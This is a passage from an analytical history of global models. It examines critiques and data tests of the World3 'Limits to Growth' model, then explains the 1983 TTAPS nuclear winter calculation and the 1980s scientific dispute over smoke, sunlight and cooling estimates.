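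Even with the larger reserves, the table is not a good guide to scarcity. On those figures, the world would have used up its gold by about 2001 and its copper, natural gas and oil by about 2022, but it has used up none of them. Stavins explained that the method fails because people find more of a resource and use less of it when it becomes more expensive. The table described what would happen if neither reserves nor the growth of use responded to scarcity, but readers forgot that condition.

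### Nordhaus's second critique

In 1992 three of the book's four authors published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, with a slightly revised World3. Nordhaus responded with "Lethal Model 2," in which he built a much simpler model of his own. Output Y depends on technology H, labor L, capital K, natural resources R and land T:

Y = H × L^0.6 × K^0.2 × R^0.1 × T^0.1

The exponents mean, for example, that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%. Nordhaus assumed that capital grows in step with output, land is fixed, population grows by 1% a year, and the flow of resources shrinks by 0.5% a year. Income per person then rises only if technology improves by more than

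0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The first term is the loss from spreading limited land and resources over more people, and the second is the loss from the shrinking flow of resources. Nordhaus had told Oltmans in an interview that nobody knew for sure how fast technology had to advance, but he now had an estimate of the required rate. Technology in developed countries had historically improved by 1% to 2% a year.

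This result also depends on a structural choice. With fixed exponents, labor and capital can always make up for lost resources. If production needs some minimum amount of a resource, that resource limits output, which eventually shrinks as fast as the resource does unless there is enough technical progress. Nordhaus called this a "lethal condition" and described three others: essential land, a population that grows whenever incomes rise, and a pollutant with a catastrophic threshold. He said World3 met all four.

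Nordhaus's example of such a pollutant was carbon dioxide. If doubling its concentration would be catastrophic, and if emissions per unit of output could never fall, the world could sustain only about a quarter more emissions than in 1992, and so only slightly more output. He said that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. But he accepted that theory alone could not rule out decline, and only evidence about substitution, technology and population could settle the dispute.

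He therefore estimated how much limited resources would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. For energy, he compared a model with realistic supplies to one with unlimited fuel at current prices. He estimated the other effects from separate studies:

| Source of the slowdown | Loss of world output in 2050 | Loss of annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
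| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.309 |

The total would reduce growth in income per person from 1.6% to 1.29% a year. Over 70 years, income would multiply by about 2.5 instead of 3. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative and said they left out problems such as tropical deforestation.

Weitzman thought the true cost of pollution might be two or three times the amount spent on cleaning it up, which would raise the total to at most about 0.4 points. The economist Steve Keen raises a more serious objection to the figure for warming, in an article reproduced in *Testimony of Chuck Willer* (Willer, 2023). The figure comes from a 1991 study in which Nordhaus classed about 87% of US output as negligibly affected by climate change. Keen argues that Nordhaus did so largely because the work took place indoors.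 Even so, incomes would grow unless the total was more than five times too low. The estimate is better evidence against a gradual decline caused by scarce resources than against a sudden collapse, because Nordhaus added up smooth losses and included no catastrophic threshold.

By 1992 both sides had conceded some points. Nordhaus no longer said that the modelers had ignored data altogether, and acknowledged that they seemed to have calibrated some equations. He wrote that critics "would have gone too far" if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. He also reported that most resource prices had fallen relative to wages for a century but had stopped falling around 1970.

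In World3, the Meadows team had reduced resource use per unit of output, lowered birth rates and let industry invest in pollution control. In 1972 they had said that a conclusion of growth followed by collapse appeared justified "under all the assumptions we have tested so far." Twenty years later they called that pattern "by far the most frequent outcome." They still left out continuing technical progress, which Nordhaus considered a decisive omission.

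Stavins, who agreed with Nordhaus on nearly everything else, credited the first book with prompting leading economists to study resource depletion. He also found a case in which overshoot and collapse made sense. Some animal species, such as the passenger pigeon, need a minimum population to survive, and below it they decline to extinction even if hunting stops.

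## World3 tested against fifty years of data

Nordhaus wrote in 1992 that only evidence could settle the dispute over World3. The MIT team had fitted the model to the years up to 1970, so every later year offered a new test. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the 1972 runs with data up to 2000, and *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended most of the comparison to 2010. Branderhorst compared the 2004 version of World3 with data in her master's thesis, and published the results in a journal in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data more closely.

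### Proxies and measures of fit

Anyone can compare World3's population with United Nations figures, but no agency publishes a world total for "pollution" or "nonrenewable resources." The researchers used proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for such variables:

| Variable | Turner | Branderhorst | Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | UN index of industrial production | The same index, and investment in fixed capital | UN index of industrial production |
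| Food | Calories supplied per person | Calories supplied per person | Calories supplied per person |
| Services | Electricity use, literacy | Education index, spending on health and education | Education index |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon dioxide, discarded plastic | Carbon dioxide in the air |
| Resources | Energy resources left | Fossil fuels left | Fossil fuel use |

The proxies for resources and pollution are the loosest. Turner assumed that minerals would never run short and counted only energy. If the original energy supply was 60,000 exajoules, his low estimate, 76% remained in 2000. If it was 150,000, his high estimate, 91% remained. That range is wide enough to include all three runs he tested. Branderhorst's two pollution proxies differed so much that the standard run was 20% too low against one and 64% too high against the other.

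Turner measured fit in two ways, and Branderhorst adopted both. He compared the model's values and rates of change with the data in the latest year, treating gaps of up to 20% and 50% respectively as acceptable. He also calculated an average error over the whole period:

error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of data

An error of 0.2 means the model typically misses by about a fifth of the average observed value. Turner scaled most series to match the model in 1970, so he mainly tested whether it matched growth since then.

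### Which run fits best

Turner tested the standard run, the run with all the technologies together, and a stabilized run that combined technology with limits on growth. These are some of the differences between the model and the data in 2000:

| Variable | Standard run | All technologies | Stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
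| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run clearly fits best, and nobody had tuned it to these data. This is the strongest result in World3's favor. But the population match is partly luck, because the model's birth and death rates were both too high and the errors canceled. Resources also fell 1.8 to 5 times as fast in the model as in reality, and the loss of resources causes the collapse in the standard run.

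The other two runs assumed policies and technologies that the world did not adopt in 1975, so their poor fit is only weak evidence for the standard run's ending. Turner left out the run with doubled resources, which would have been a more useful comparison.

Branderhorst tested four World3 runs on ten variables, including human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of the land people need for farming, building and absorbing pollution. Her version of the model was last recalibrated to data from around 1990, so only later years provided a test. She credited a run with a variable if it came closest to the data and passed both measures of fit. If runs tied, she credited each of them. The all-technologies run scored seven, the doubled-resources run six, the standard run four and the stabilized run three. For two variables, no run passed.

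Of the two leading runs, the one with doubled resources ends in a collapse from pollution, while the all-technologies run in the 2004 version ends in a moderate decline. The margins between runs were small. On welfare, all four were within 4% of the data. The all-technologies run ranked first because its rate of change was 40% off, inside the 50% limit, while the next two were 62% and 67% off. Branderhorst warned that a few more years of data could leave her ranking "nullified or even reversed."

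Writing for the Club of Rome, she nevertheless called the close fit of all four runs "a testament to the accuracy of World3." The fit does suggest that the model represented growth reasonably well, but it is not evidence for any one ending, because the four runs end differently.

### Refitting the parameters

Nebel and colleagues selected 35 World3 parameters and eight data series, most covering 50 years. A program first tried values for each parameter between half and one and a half times the original. It kept the single change that most reduced a weighted average of the errors, then searched again from there. This average fell from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The fit improved for industry, pollution and services, among others, but worsened for food, resources and welfare.

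The refitted model still overshoots and collapses because of resource depletion. Compared with the standard run, industrial output peaks higher but earlier. Food and population peak higher and a few years later, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Nebel and colleagues placed the start of the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but wrote that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon."

Some of the new parameter values improve the fit but are not credible measurements of the world. The share of people in the labor force rises from 75% to 102%, the delay before pollution takes effect grows from 20 years to 116, and the time needed to develop urban land shrinks from ten years to about six months.

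The search's result also depended on where it started. It ended slightly below the standard amount of resources when it started from that amount, but at 1.3 times the standard amount, with a slightly better fit, when it started from twice as much. The data therefore do not determine the size of the resource stock, which strongly affects when the decline begins.

### Why a good fit says little about collapse

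In the earlier example, where resource use grows by 4% a year, extraction stays cheap until 2009, or until about 2025 if the original stock is twice as large. Until 2009, industry, food, population and pollution are the same in both cases. Only the fraction of resources remaining differs, and nobody can measure that without knowing the original stock.

Branderhorst's comparison could not use even this difference, because she gave the standard and doubled-resources runs the same resource curve. She did so because both runs start at 100%, but the same consumption uses up a smaller percentage of a larger stock.

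Refitting the model makes a match easier still. Turner described his series as roughly second-degree polynomials, smooth curves that can each be defined by three numbers. Eight such curves take about 24 numbers, fewer than the 35 parameters that Nebel and colleagues could adjust. The model's structure limits the curves it can produce, and their refit removed less than a fifth of the error. Even so, a match obtained by adjusting that many parameters is weaker evidence than Turner's comparison with unaltered runs from 1972.

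Brian Hayes raised a similar concern in American Scientist after rebuilding World3 line by line. Its stocks have to balance, but the equations linking them can take almost any form, and their constants give the modeler "a great many degrees of freedom." He contrasted World3 with climate models, which rest on well-understood physics, decades of carefully checked measurements and the work of several hundred people. World3 came from a small team that did no statistical analysis of its errors. Hayes knew of Turner's 2008 comparison but still judged the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument." He agreed with the book that exponential growth cannot continue forever, though a model with 150 equations is not needed to reach that conclusion.

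### The defense of the pattern

Defenders reply that critics should judge World3 by its pattern, not by its dates or individual parameters. Turner argued that the MIT team had calibrated the whole system at once, so that population, food and industry all had to behave reasonably together. He reasoned that a serious flaw in one part would probably have spread to the others and spoiled the match with the data. He also reran the 1970s test in which small parameter changes appeared to prevent the collapse, and found that they only delayed it. He added that systems that grow quickly and respond late to warning signs generally overshoot.

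This is a fair answer to critics who read exact dates from the 1972 graphs, since the book disclaimed such precision. But these studies measure fit by comparing the model with the data at particular dates. If dates do not matter, the close match up to 2000 also loses much of its value. That leaves the general argument about growth and delay, which Forrester had made before any of these tests.

Turner accepted that data from the growth phase could not fully confirm the model. That would require either the collapse itself or independent evidence for the model's thresholds. In 2014 he looked for such evidence in the oil industry, using the energy return on investment (EROI), which is the energy a fuel supplies divided by the energy needed to obtain it. If machinery in the oil industry uses about as much energy per unit of capital as machinery elsewhere, then

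share of capital needed for extraction ≈ 1 ÷ EROI

Estimates of EROI for oil ranged from 10 to 20, which gives a share of 5% to 10%. Turner assumed that about half the conventional oil was gone. World3's table gives 10% at that point, which roughly agrees with the estimates.

This is a better test than matching growth curves, because it examines the mechanism behind the collapse. But it covers only the part of the table where extraction is still cheap, and the collapse depends on the later part, where the cost climbs steeply. The test also uses a single fuel to represent everything people mine. When Turner assumed that better technology would keep extraction cheap for longer, the collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper.

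### Using the model for new questions

A University of Toronto study shows how a model's reputation for accuracy can encourage new uses of it. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) asked whether World3 could help estimate the environmental burden of computing. They cited the earlier comparisons as support for the model, then added pollution from AI data centers to the standard run. They calculated this pollution from the share of industrial output spent on AI and the carbon emissions and electronic waste associated with that spending. They assumed that pollution per unit would fall as equipment became more efficient.

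With this addition, pollution peaked later and 4% higher, and 45% more remained in 2100. Guliyeva and colleagues concluded that World3 was a viable tool because its output changed as they expected. That is a weak test, because a model that adds up sources of pollution will show more pollution when someone adds a source. The researchers did not compare the size of the effect with measurements. They called the work a proof of concept and warned that new evidence could change their figures by a factor of ten.

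The 45% figure also comes from the end of the century, long after the collapse in the standard run. Nebel and colleagues wrote that the model's connections are valid only "for the rising edge," because people would reorganize society during a collapse. The Toronto study missed another of their qualifications, reporting that their refit had delayed the collapse by fifty years when only the pollution peak had moved that far.

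### The downturn that did not arrive

The standard run's date for an industrial decline has passed. In 2014 Turner wrote that industrial output per person in that run begins a sharp fall in about 2015, and suggested that the early stages of a collapse "might even be underway." His industrial data ended in 2007. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues found that growth in the UN index of industrial production had slowed, but saw no turning point yet. They did find recent declines in welfare and education and a rise in the death rate in 2020, but these changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and World3 does not model epidemics.

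Berndt Warm reran their version of World3 in *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (2026), a guest essay published in January, and confirmed that it predicts a slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest. He saw no such slump in motor vehicle production, which peaked in 2017 and was near a second peak in 2025. Vehicles are only a small part of industry, so this is a narrower measure than the UN index, but it is still hard to reconcile with a worldwide industrial collapse.

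Warm blamed the pandemic for distorting the data used in the refit. He changed one parameter, raising the original resource stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tons because that value best matched vehicle production. This moved the industrial peak to about the present. According to his reading of the earlier studies, the date has shifted as follows:

| Run | Peak in industrial output |
|---|---|
| Standard run, 1972 | About 2010 |
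| Reference run, 1974 | About 2018 |
| Standard run, 2004 version | About 2020 |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | About 2023 |
| Warm, 2026 | About 2026 |

Changing a parameter after a failed forecast is not suspicious in itself, and AI forecasters have revised their dates too. The predicted peak has moved by only about 16 years in more than half a century, so it has not been pushed back as fast as time has passed. A revision is most convincing when independent evidence supports the new value. Warm looked for such evidence by extrapolating the decline in fossil fuel production relative to the total already extracted. He estimated 2.05 trillion tons for the world, then reduced this to 1.8 trillion. His estimate matched the 1.55 trillion figure only when he excluded China, although World3 covers the whole world.

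Resource estimates are uncertain enough to allow many more revisions. In the example with 4% growth, extraction becomes harder about four years later if the stock is 19% larger, the size of Warm's increase. Turner's high estimate of energy resources is two and a half times his low one, a difference that would mean a delay of about 22 years in the same example.

Warm wrote that vehicle production could still match any of three resource values, depending on what happens from 2026 to 2028. Data from those years could therefore show that his date is wrong, but not that the collapse itself is wrong, because assuming a larger stock would again postpone it. To make the collapse testable, a modeler would have to set the resource stock in advance from geological evidence and name a year by which industrial output per person must have fallen.

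## How the 1983 nuclear winter calculation worked

Unlike World3, which is built from feedback loops, the TTAPS calculation is closer to a sequence in which each step supplies the input for the next. Bombs start fires, fires make smoke, smoke blocks sunlight, and the land cools.

### From dust to smoke

In 1982, Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, made the first numerical estimate of the smoke a nuclear war would produce. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Crutzen had been reviewing a 1975 US National Academy report and worried that it dealt with dust but neglected smoke. He and Birks assumed that a million square kilometers of forest would burn. As the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) summarizes their result, the fires would last two months and spread 200 to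 400 million metric tons of particles (200 to 400 teragrams, or Tg) over half of the Northern Hemisphere. Summer sunlight at noon would fall by a factor of 2 to 150. Crutzen and Birks suggested that burning cities and oil stores might add even more smoke, but they did not calculate how much the land would cool.

The TTAPS study grew out of earlier research on atmospheric dust. In late 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a dust storm that covered the planet. According to Sagan's *Parade* article, its instruments showed as the storm cleared that the dust had absorbed sunlight and warmed the air around it, while the ground below had become much colder than usual. Sagan, Pollack and Toon then applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated that they generally cooled the planet by a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. Turco had meanwhile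 helped build a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere for research on the extinction of the dinosaurs.

The volcanic eruptions tested the group's method for calculating how particles affect temperature, but not its estimates of how much smoke a war would make. The cooling it predicted for a war was also tens of times larger than the cooling after the eruptions.

Smoke also affects sunlight differently from dust. In *Nuclear winter: A matter of degrees*, Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman (1985) explain that dust mostly scatters sunlight, much of it forward, so a good deal still reaches the ground. Soot, the black carbon in smoke, absorbs sunlight strongly but lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, which is the reverse of the greenhouse effect.

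### From a war to a mass of smoke

The calculation starts with an assumed war. In the baseline case, the two sides explode 5,000 megatons, a large part of their strategic arsenals. They aim 1,000 megatons at cities and industry and 4,000 at military targets. Explosions at ground level, for example on missile silos, raise 960 million tonnes of dust, and explosions in the air start fires.

The next step is the source term, the amount and kind of smoke that enters the air. For each type of fire, the mass of smoke is a product of five factors:

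smoke = area burned × fuel per unit area × fraction of fuel burned × smoke per unit of fuel burned × fraction not rained out

The last factor allows for "black rain," the sooty rain that can fall from the cloud above a large fire, as it did at Hiroshima. These are the TTAPS values as Levi and Rothman report them, converted to kilograms and square meters:

| | Forests | City centers | Rest of cities |
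|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel (kg per m²) | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Fraction burned | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Smoke per kg burned | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Fraction not rained out | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 80 | 14 | 115 |

The outer parts of cities, for example, hold 6,840 Tg of wood, plastic, oil and other fuel, based on 30 kg per square meter over 228 billion square meters. Half of this fuel burns, and 4.5% of what burns becomes smoke, for a total of 154 Tg. Rain removes a quarter of the smoke, leaving 115 Tg. The three types of fire together give about 210 Tg, and long smoldering fires bring the baseline to about 225 Tg.

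City centers contribute little smoke because they are small and the group assumed that intense firestorms there would burn cleanly and cause more rain. Cities as a whole receive a fifth of the explosive power but still produce more than half of the smoke.

### How the errors multiply

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If all five were double their true values, the estimate would be 32 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each of the five were typically off by a factor of two, the estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 4.7.

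In 1985, Levi and Rothman put together ranges they considered reasonable, which they called a personal judgment. For the outer parts of cities, the area burned, the fuel burned per square meter and the smoke per kilogram of fuel could each vary by a factor of four, and the fraction left after rain by a factor of two. The highest product is therefore 128 times the lowest, about 365 Tg of smoke against 3. Either extreme requires all four factors to be at the same end of their ranges. When Levi and Rothman treated all values within each range as equally likely and combined all the fires, they got 4 to 318 Tg.

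The TTAPS baseline is within that range, but some of its inputs were high. Its burned city area equals Levi and Rothman's upper limit, which they considered very improbable. To burn that much, the two sides would have to spread their 1,000 megatons evenly over nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Real war plans aim many warheads at the same place, perhaps 60 at Moscow, and a second bomb on a burning district adds little smoke.

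The forest figure was a rough estimate that later work did not support. A detailed 1985 study concluded that a 4,100-megaton attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 km² of forest, even in the most flammable season. Using that area instead of 500,000 km² would reduce the forests' contribution from 80 Tg to 11 Tg.

Researchers had little evidence for several of the other factors. Estimates of fuel relied on a few surveys of the contents of American buildings, and nobody had comparable figures for Soviet cities. Estimates of smoke per kilogram came from laboratory fires and deliberate forest burns, which are far smaller than a burning city. Still, researchers could see from the formula what to measure. A survey of buildings or a test fire could narrow the estimate of one factor without settling the whole question.

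### From smoke to sunlight

Optical depth measures how strongly a smoke layer blocks light. It is the mass of smoke above each square meter multiplied by a coefficient, the area of light that one gram of smoke can block:

optical depth = coefficient × mass of smoke ÷ area covered

The baseline case has 2.25 × 10¹⁴ grams of smoke. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere's 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square meters, that is 0.88 grams above each square meter, roughly the weight of a small paper clip. Levi and Rothman list the TTAPS coefficient for absorption alone as 2 square meters per gram. Multiplying this by 0.88 grams per square meter gives an optical depth of 1.76.

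The share of a direct beam that gets through is e to the minus optical depth. With the sun overhead, e^−1.76 is 0.17, so 17% of the light is not absorbed. When the sun is 60 degrees from the vertical, its light travels twice as far through the smoke, and only 3% gets through.

Smoke scatters light as well as absorbing it, and the extinction coefficient includes both effects. If each gram scattered as much light as it absorbed, an assumption made only for illustration, the optical depth would be 3.5 and even a beam from directly overhead would fall to 3% of its original intensity. Some of the scattered light would still reach the ground as a dim glow from the whole sky. These figures are consistent with the paper's result that average light could fall to "a few percent of ambient."

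Because the relationship is exponential, the amount of smoke matters a great deal in the middle of the range. Counting absorption only and an overhead sun, these are the results for different amounts:

| Smoke (Tg) | Optical depth | Light that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 22.5 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 112.5 | 0.88 | 41% |
| 225 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 318 | 2.49 | 8% |

The first and last rows are the ends of Levi and Rothman's range for smoke, which runs from a slight haze to near darkness. Crutzen and Birks's estimate of lost sunlight was also wide because light falls exponentially with optical depth. An optical depth of 0.7 cuts sunlight by a factor of 2, and an optical depth of 5 cuts it by a factor of 150, so a sevenfold uncertainty in optical depth became a 75-fold uncertainty in light.

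### From darkness to cold

How much the ground cools depends on where the smoke is. Levi and Rothman illustrate this with a deliberately crude model of three layers: the ground, a layer of greenhouse gases, and smoke that absorbs all sunlight but lets infrared heat through.

Sunlight supplies an average of 340 watts per square meter, of which the Earth normally reflects 30%, leaving 238. Greenhouse gases absorb the heat that the ground gives off and return half of it to the ground. To give off as much heat as it receives, the ground must emit twice 238 watts, which it does at 30°C. If smoke lies above the gases, it absorbs all 340 watts and radiates half upward and half downward. Only 170 watts enter the air below, and the ground settles at −39°C. If the smoke lies beneath the gases, the gases still trap heat and the ground settles at 9°C.

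The real atmosphere is much more complex, but the height of the smoke also made a large difference in detailed calculations. In one study with a single-column model, the surface cooled by 32°C when the smoke was equally dense from the ground to 10 km, and by 22°C when most of it was lower down.

Height also determines how long the smoke lasts. Rain and other processes clear particles from the lowest few kilometers within about a week. Clearing them from the upper troposphere, the top of the weather layer, takes one or two weeks. Fine particles in the stratosphere, above about 13 km, can stay for more than a year. The TTAPS group placed only about 5% of the smoke that high, according to the National Academies, whereas nuclear fireballs carried a good share of the dust there. In their results, smoke caused the deep cold and dust prolonged it. With dust alone, land temperatures fell by at most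 7°C but were still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

### The baseline war and the attack on cities

The group simulated several dozen nuclear wars, from 100 to 25,000 megatons. In the 5,000-megaton baseline, land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell by about 35°C, to a minimum of −23°C, and stayed below freezing for months. The TTAPS abstract gives land temperatures of −15°C to −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons.

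The second well-known case involved 100 megatons, all exploded in the air over city centers. It used 2% of the baseline's explosive power but produced 60% as much smoke, and the cooling was about as sharp. According to the abstract, the threshold for major effects on the climate "may be very low." In *Parade*, Sagan called this result perhaps the group's greatest surprise and presented it as evidence that even small nuclear wars could be devastating.

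The attack was small only in megatons. Levi and Rothman calculated that the bombs would have to burn the centers of about 1,000 cities, virtually every city in the developed countries with more than 100,000 people. More than 500 million people lived in those cities.

For this case, the group had also doubled the fuel per square meter in city centers, doubled the share of each city that counted as center, and more than doubled the smoke left after burning and rain. Together these changes raised the smoke from the fires almost tenfold. With the baseline inputs, the same attack would have made roughly 14 Tg, which would absorb only about a tenth of the light from an overhead sun. The higher values could have been right, since nobody knew the true ones. But the result depended on them at least as much as on the number of megatons, so it was weak support for a threshold stated in megatons.

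### What a single column leaves out

The TTAPS climate model was one-dimensional. It represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column with average conditions, and calculated how sunlight, infrared heat and rising air moved energy up and down, but included no horizontal movement.

The most important omission was the ocean, which stores heat and would keep warming the air over nearby land. The temperatures above are for a planet covered entirely by land. The group acknowledged this and ran the model again with an ocean surface. Comparing the two runs, it estimated that the real temperature drop would be about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller on coasts. These corrections reduce the baseline drop of 35°C to about 25°C inland and 10°C on the coast. The minimum temperature becomes roughly −12°C inland and slightly above freezing on the coast.

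The model was a column of averages with no seasons, so it gave the same result for a war in July as for one in January. The abstract's statement that land would freeze "even in summer" therefore needed support from outside the model.

The model had no winds to carry smoke away from the burning cities, so the group assumed that the smoke covered the whole hemisphere evenly from the start, although in the abstract it expected real smoke and dust to take one to two weeks to circle the Earth. Evenly spread smoke blocks more light than the same amount of smoke in patches. If the baseline smoke covered only half of the hemisphere, its optical depth there would double to 3.5 and 3% of the light would get through. The other half would have full sun, so the average across the hemisphere would be 51% instead of 17%.

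Other gaps could have made the forecast too mild. Warm smoke above cold ground makes the air unusually stable, which hinders the rain that would wash the smoke out. Sagan wrote in *Parade* that the group might therefore have "severely underestimated" how long the cold and dark would last. He acknowledged that winds would thin the smoke in the north by carrying some of it south, but expected the effects to remain intolerable in many cases. Finding out which errors were larger required three-dimensional climate models, which began to appear at about the same time.

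In the abstract, the group called its results "necessarily imprecise" because many different wars were possible and the physical parameters were uncertain, but judged that the most probable effects were serious. This was fair, since the group had shown that a large war could put enough smoke into the air to darken a hemisphere but had much less reason to prefer −23°C to a figure ten or twenty degrees warmer.

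### From *Parade* to *Science*

Scientists reviewed the work at a meeting on April 22–26, 1983, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article by Sagan (1983). The public heard about it through an article by Sagan in *Parade* on October 30 and a conference in Washington on October 31 and November 1.

In the *Parade* article, Sagan acknowledged uncertainty in general terms. He wrote that nuclear war "can be treated only theoretically" and that the group might have missed something important that would make the effects milder. He thought unpleasant surprises were more likely, because scientists had underestimated the effects of nuclear weapons several times before. He also reported that more than 100 scientists had examined the results and that only details remained in dispute.

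He was less careful with the numbers. He wrote that land temperatures fell to −25°C everywhere except on "narrow strips of coastline," without mentioning the 30% correction for the interiors of continents. He also didn't explain that the 100-megaton case used different inputs from the baseline, or say how many cities it would burn. Readers of the article could learn that the theory might be wrong, but not that the group itself expected less cooling than its headline figure.

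Nader recalled in *The Dark Nuclear Winter* that the conference had few empty chairs and a great many television cameras. Sagan and Ehrlich gave the summaries on the first day. Panels went into the details on the second, but many in the audience did not come back for them. Reason reports a suggestion that the American invasion of Grenada the week before had helped the coverage, because press restrictions there left reporters short of news.

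*Science* published the TTAPS paper on December 23, more than seven weeks after the conference. Until then, scientists outside the review had no journal article in which to check the inputs.

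## The dispute over nuclear winter, 1983 to 1991

When *Science* published the TTAPS paper in December 1983, other groups had already calculated a similar cooling, including one at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. According to Portside, a longer version of the TTAPS paper had been circulating privately for some months when Livermore did its own study. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) considered a war with more than 6,000 weapons in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, an internal report dated August 15. They found that it could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature" (quoted by the National Security Archive). Later that month Michael MacCracken, one of the project's leaders, presented the work at a conference in Erice, Sicily, and estimated that smoke would cool the middle of continents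 by perhaps a few tens of degrees Celsius.

Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences spoke at the same conference. He and Georgiy Stenchikov had run the first three-dimensional simulation, on a computer with less memory than an IBM personal computer. Their model showed cooling of 20 to 40°C, according to *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a review for the US Air Force.

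Sagan soon cited half a dozen calculations as confirmation. Muench and colleagues doubted that the agreement meant much. The groups had used the same or similar smoke estimates, and all had skipped the first days, when rain might remove some of the smoke. They had also assumed smoke so thick that hardly any sunlight got through. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen remarked that an optical depth of 3 or 30 would give the same temperature, because the ground is dark either way. The agreement among the early studies was therefore evidence about what dense smoke would do, but not about whether a war would produce it.

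### Letting the smoke move

A three-dimensional climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how heat, wind and moisture pass between them. Unlike the TTAPS column model, it can include oceans and seasons. Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, published their first run of such a model in *Nature* in March 1984. They held a band of smoke with an absorption optical depth of 3 in place between 30 and 60 degrees north.

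Ten days into the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees was below freezing, while western Europe and the western United States cooled much less. Cooling over land in the latitude band averaged 25°C in July, 18°C in April and 4°C in January, when little sunlight reaches the ground even without smoke. The July figure matches what the TTAPS group had expected inland after allowing for the ocean, although the NCAR group assumed thicker smoke.

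In 1985 Thompson used a model in which winds carried the smoke. He simulated the release of 180 Tg over the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, and within ten days the smoke had reached almost everywhere north of 10 degrees. Sunlight heated the smoke, and rising air took some of it above 20 km. Land at middle latitudes cooled by 23°C in July, nearly as much as with the fixed band of smoke. But the model did not simulate rain washing the smoke out.

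Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added rain to their simulation. They also ran a control in which the particles did not absorb sunlight. After two to three weeks, little of the control material remained, most of it below 5 km. In the run with sunlight-absorbing smoke, most of the surviving smoke was above 5 km and some was above 25 km. Because the runs differed only in whether the particles absorbed sunlight, solar heating must have lifted the smoke, an effect researchers call self-lofting.

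Self-lofting also protects the smoke from rain. In the Los Alamos run, air near 15 km over the Arctic warmed by about 100°C, which suppressed rain clouds and left the smoke above the weather. These are the July results, with Thompson's for comparison:

| Smoke released (Tg) | Share left after 40 days, Los Alamos | Cooling, Los Alamos | Cooling, Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | | |
| 20 | 22% | | |
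| 60 | 35% | 10°C | 14°C |
| 170 (Thompson: 180) | 36% | 20°C | 23°C |
| 500 (Thompson: 540) | 28% | 30°C | 26°C |

A small amount of smoke heats the air too little to avoid being washed out by rain. Releasing twelve times as much smoke (60 Tg instead of 5 Tg) left sixty times as much in the air after 40 days. Season also mattered. Of 170 Tg released in January, only 14% remained after 40 days. Sagan had warned in 1983 that heating might keep the smoke up longer than the TTAPS group had calculated, and this result supported him for a summer war.

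### How much smoke

Better climate models could not determine how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, because that was one of their inputs. The US Defense Department asked the National Research Council to examine the question, and a committee of 18 scientists wrote *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The committee estimated that a baseline war of 6,500 megatons would produce 180 Tg of smoke. According to the National Academies, the range across all its cases was 20 to 650 Tg, with a cooling of 10 to 20°C.

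If the smoke were spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere and absorbed light at the TTAPS value, 20 Tg would let through about 85% of the light from an overhead sun, and 650 Tg would let through less than 1%. The committee's range therefore extended from haze to near darkness. Even so, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory memo criticized the report for having "deemphasized a bit" the uncertainty about emissions from fires.

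The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, spent three years on a two-volume study with help from some 350 scientists. Its volume on the atmosphere, published in early 1986, also gave a cooling of 10 to 20°C. The match was not independent confirmation, because Turco and Ackerman of the TTAPS group helped write the volume, as did Crutzen and MacCracken, and Muench and colleagues noted that the various committees had consulted many of the same experts.

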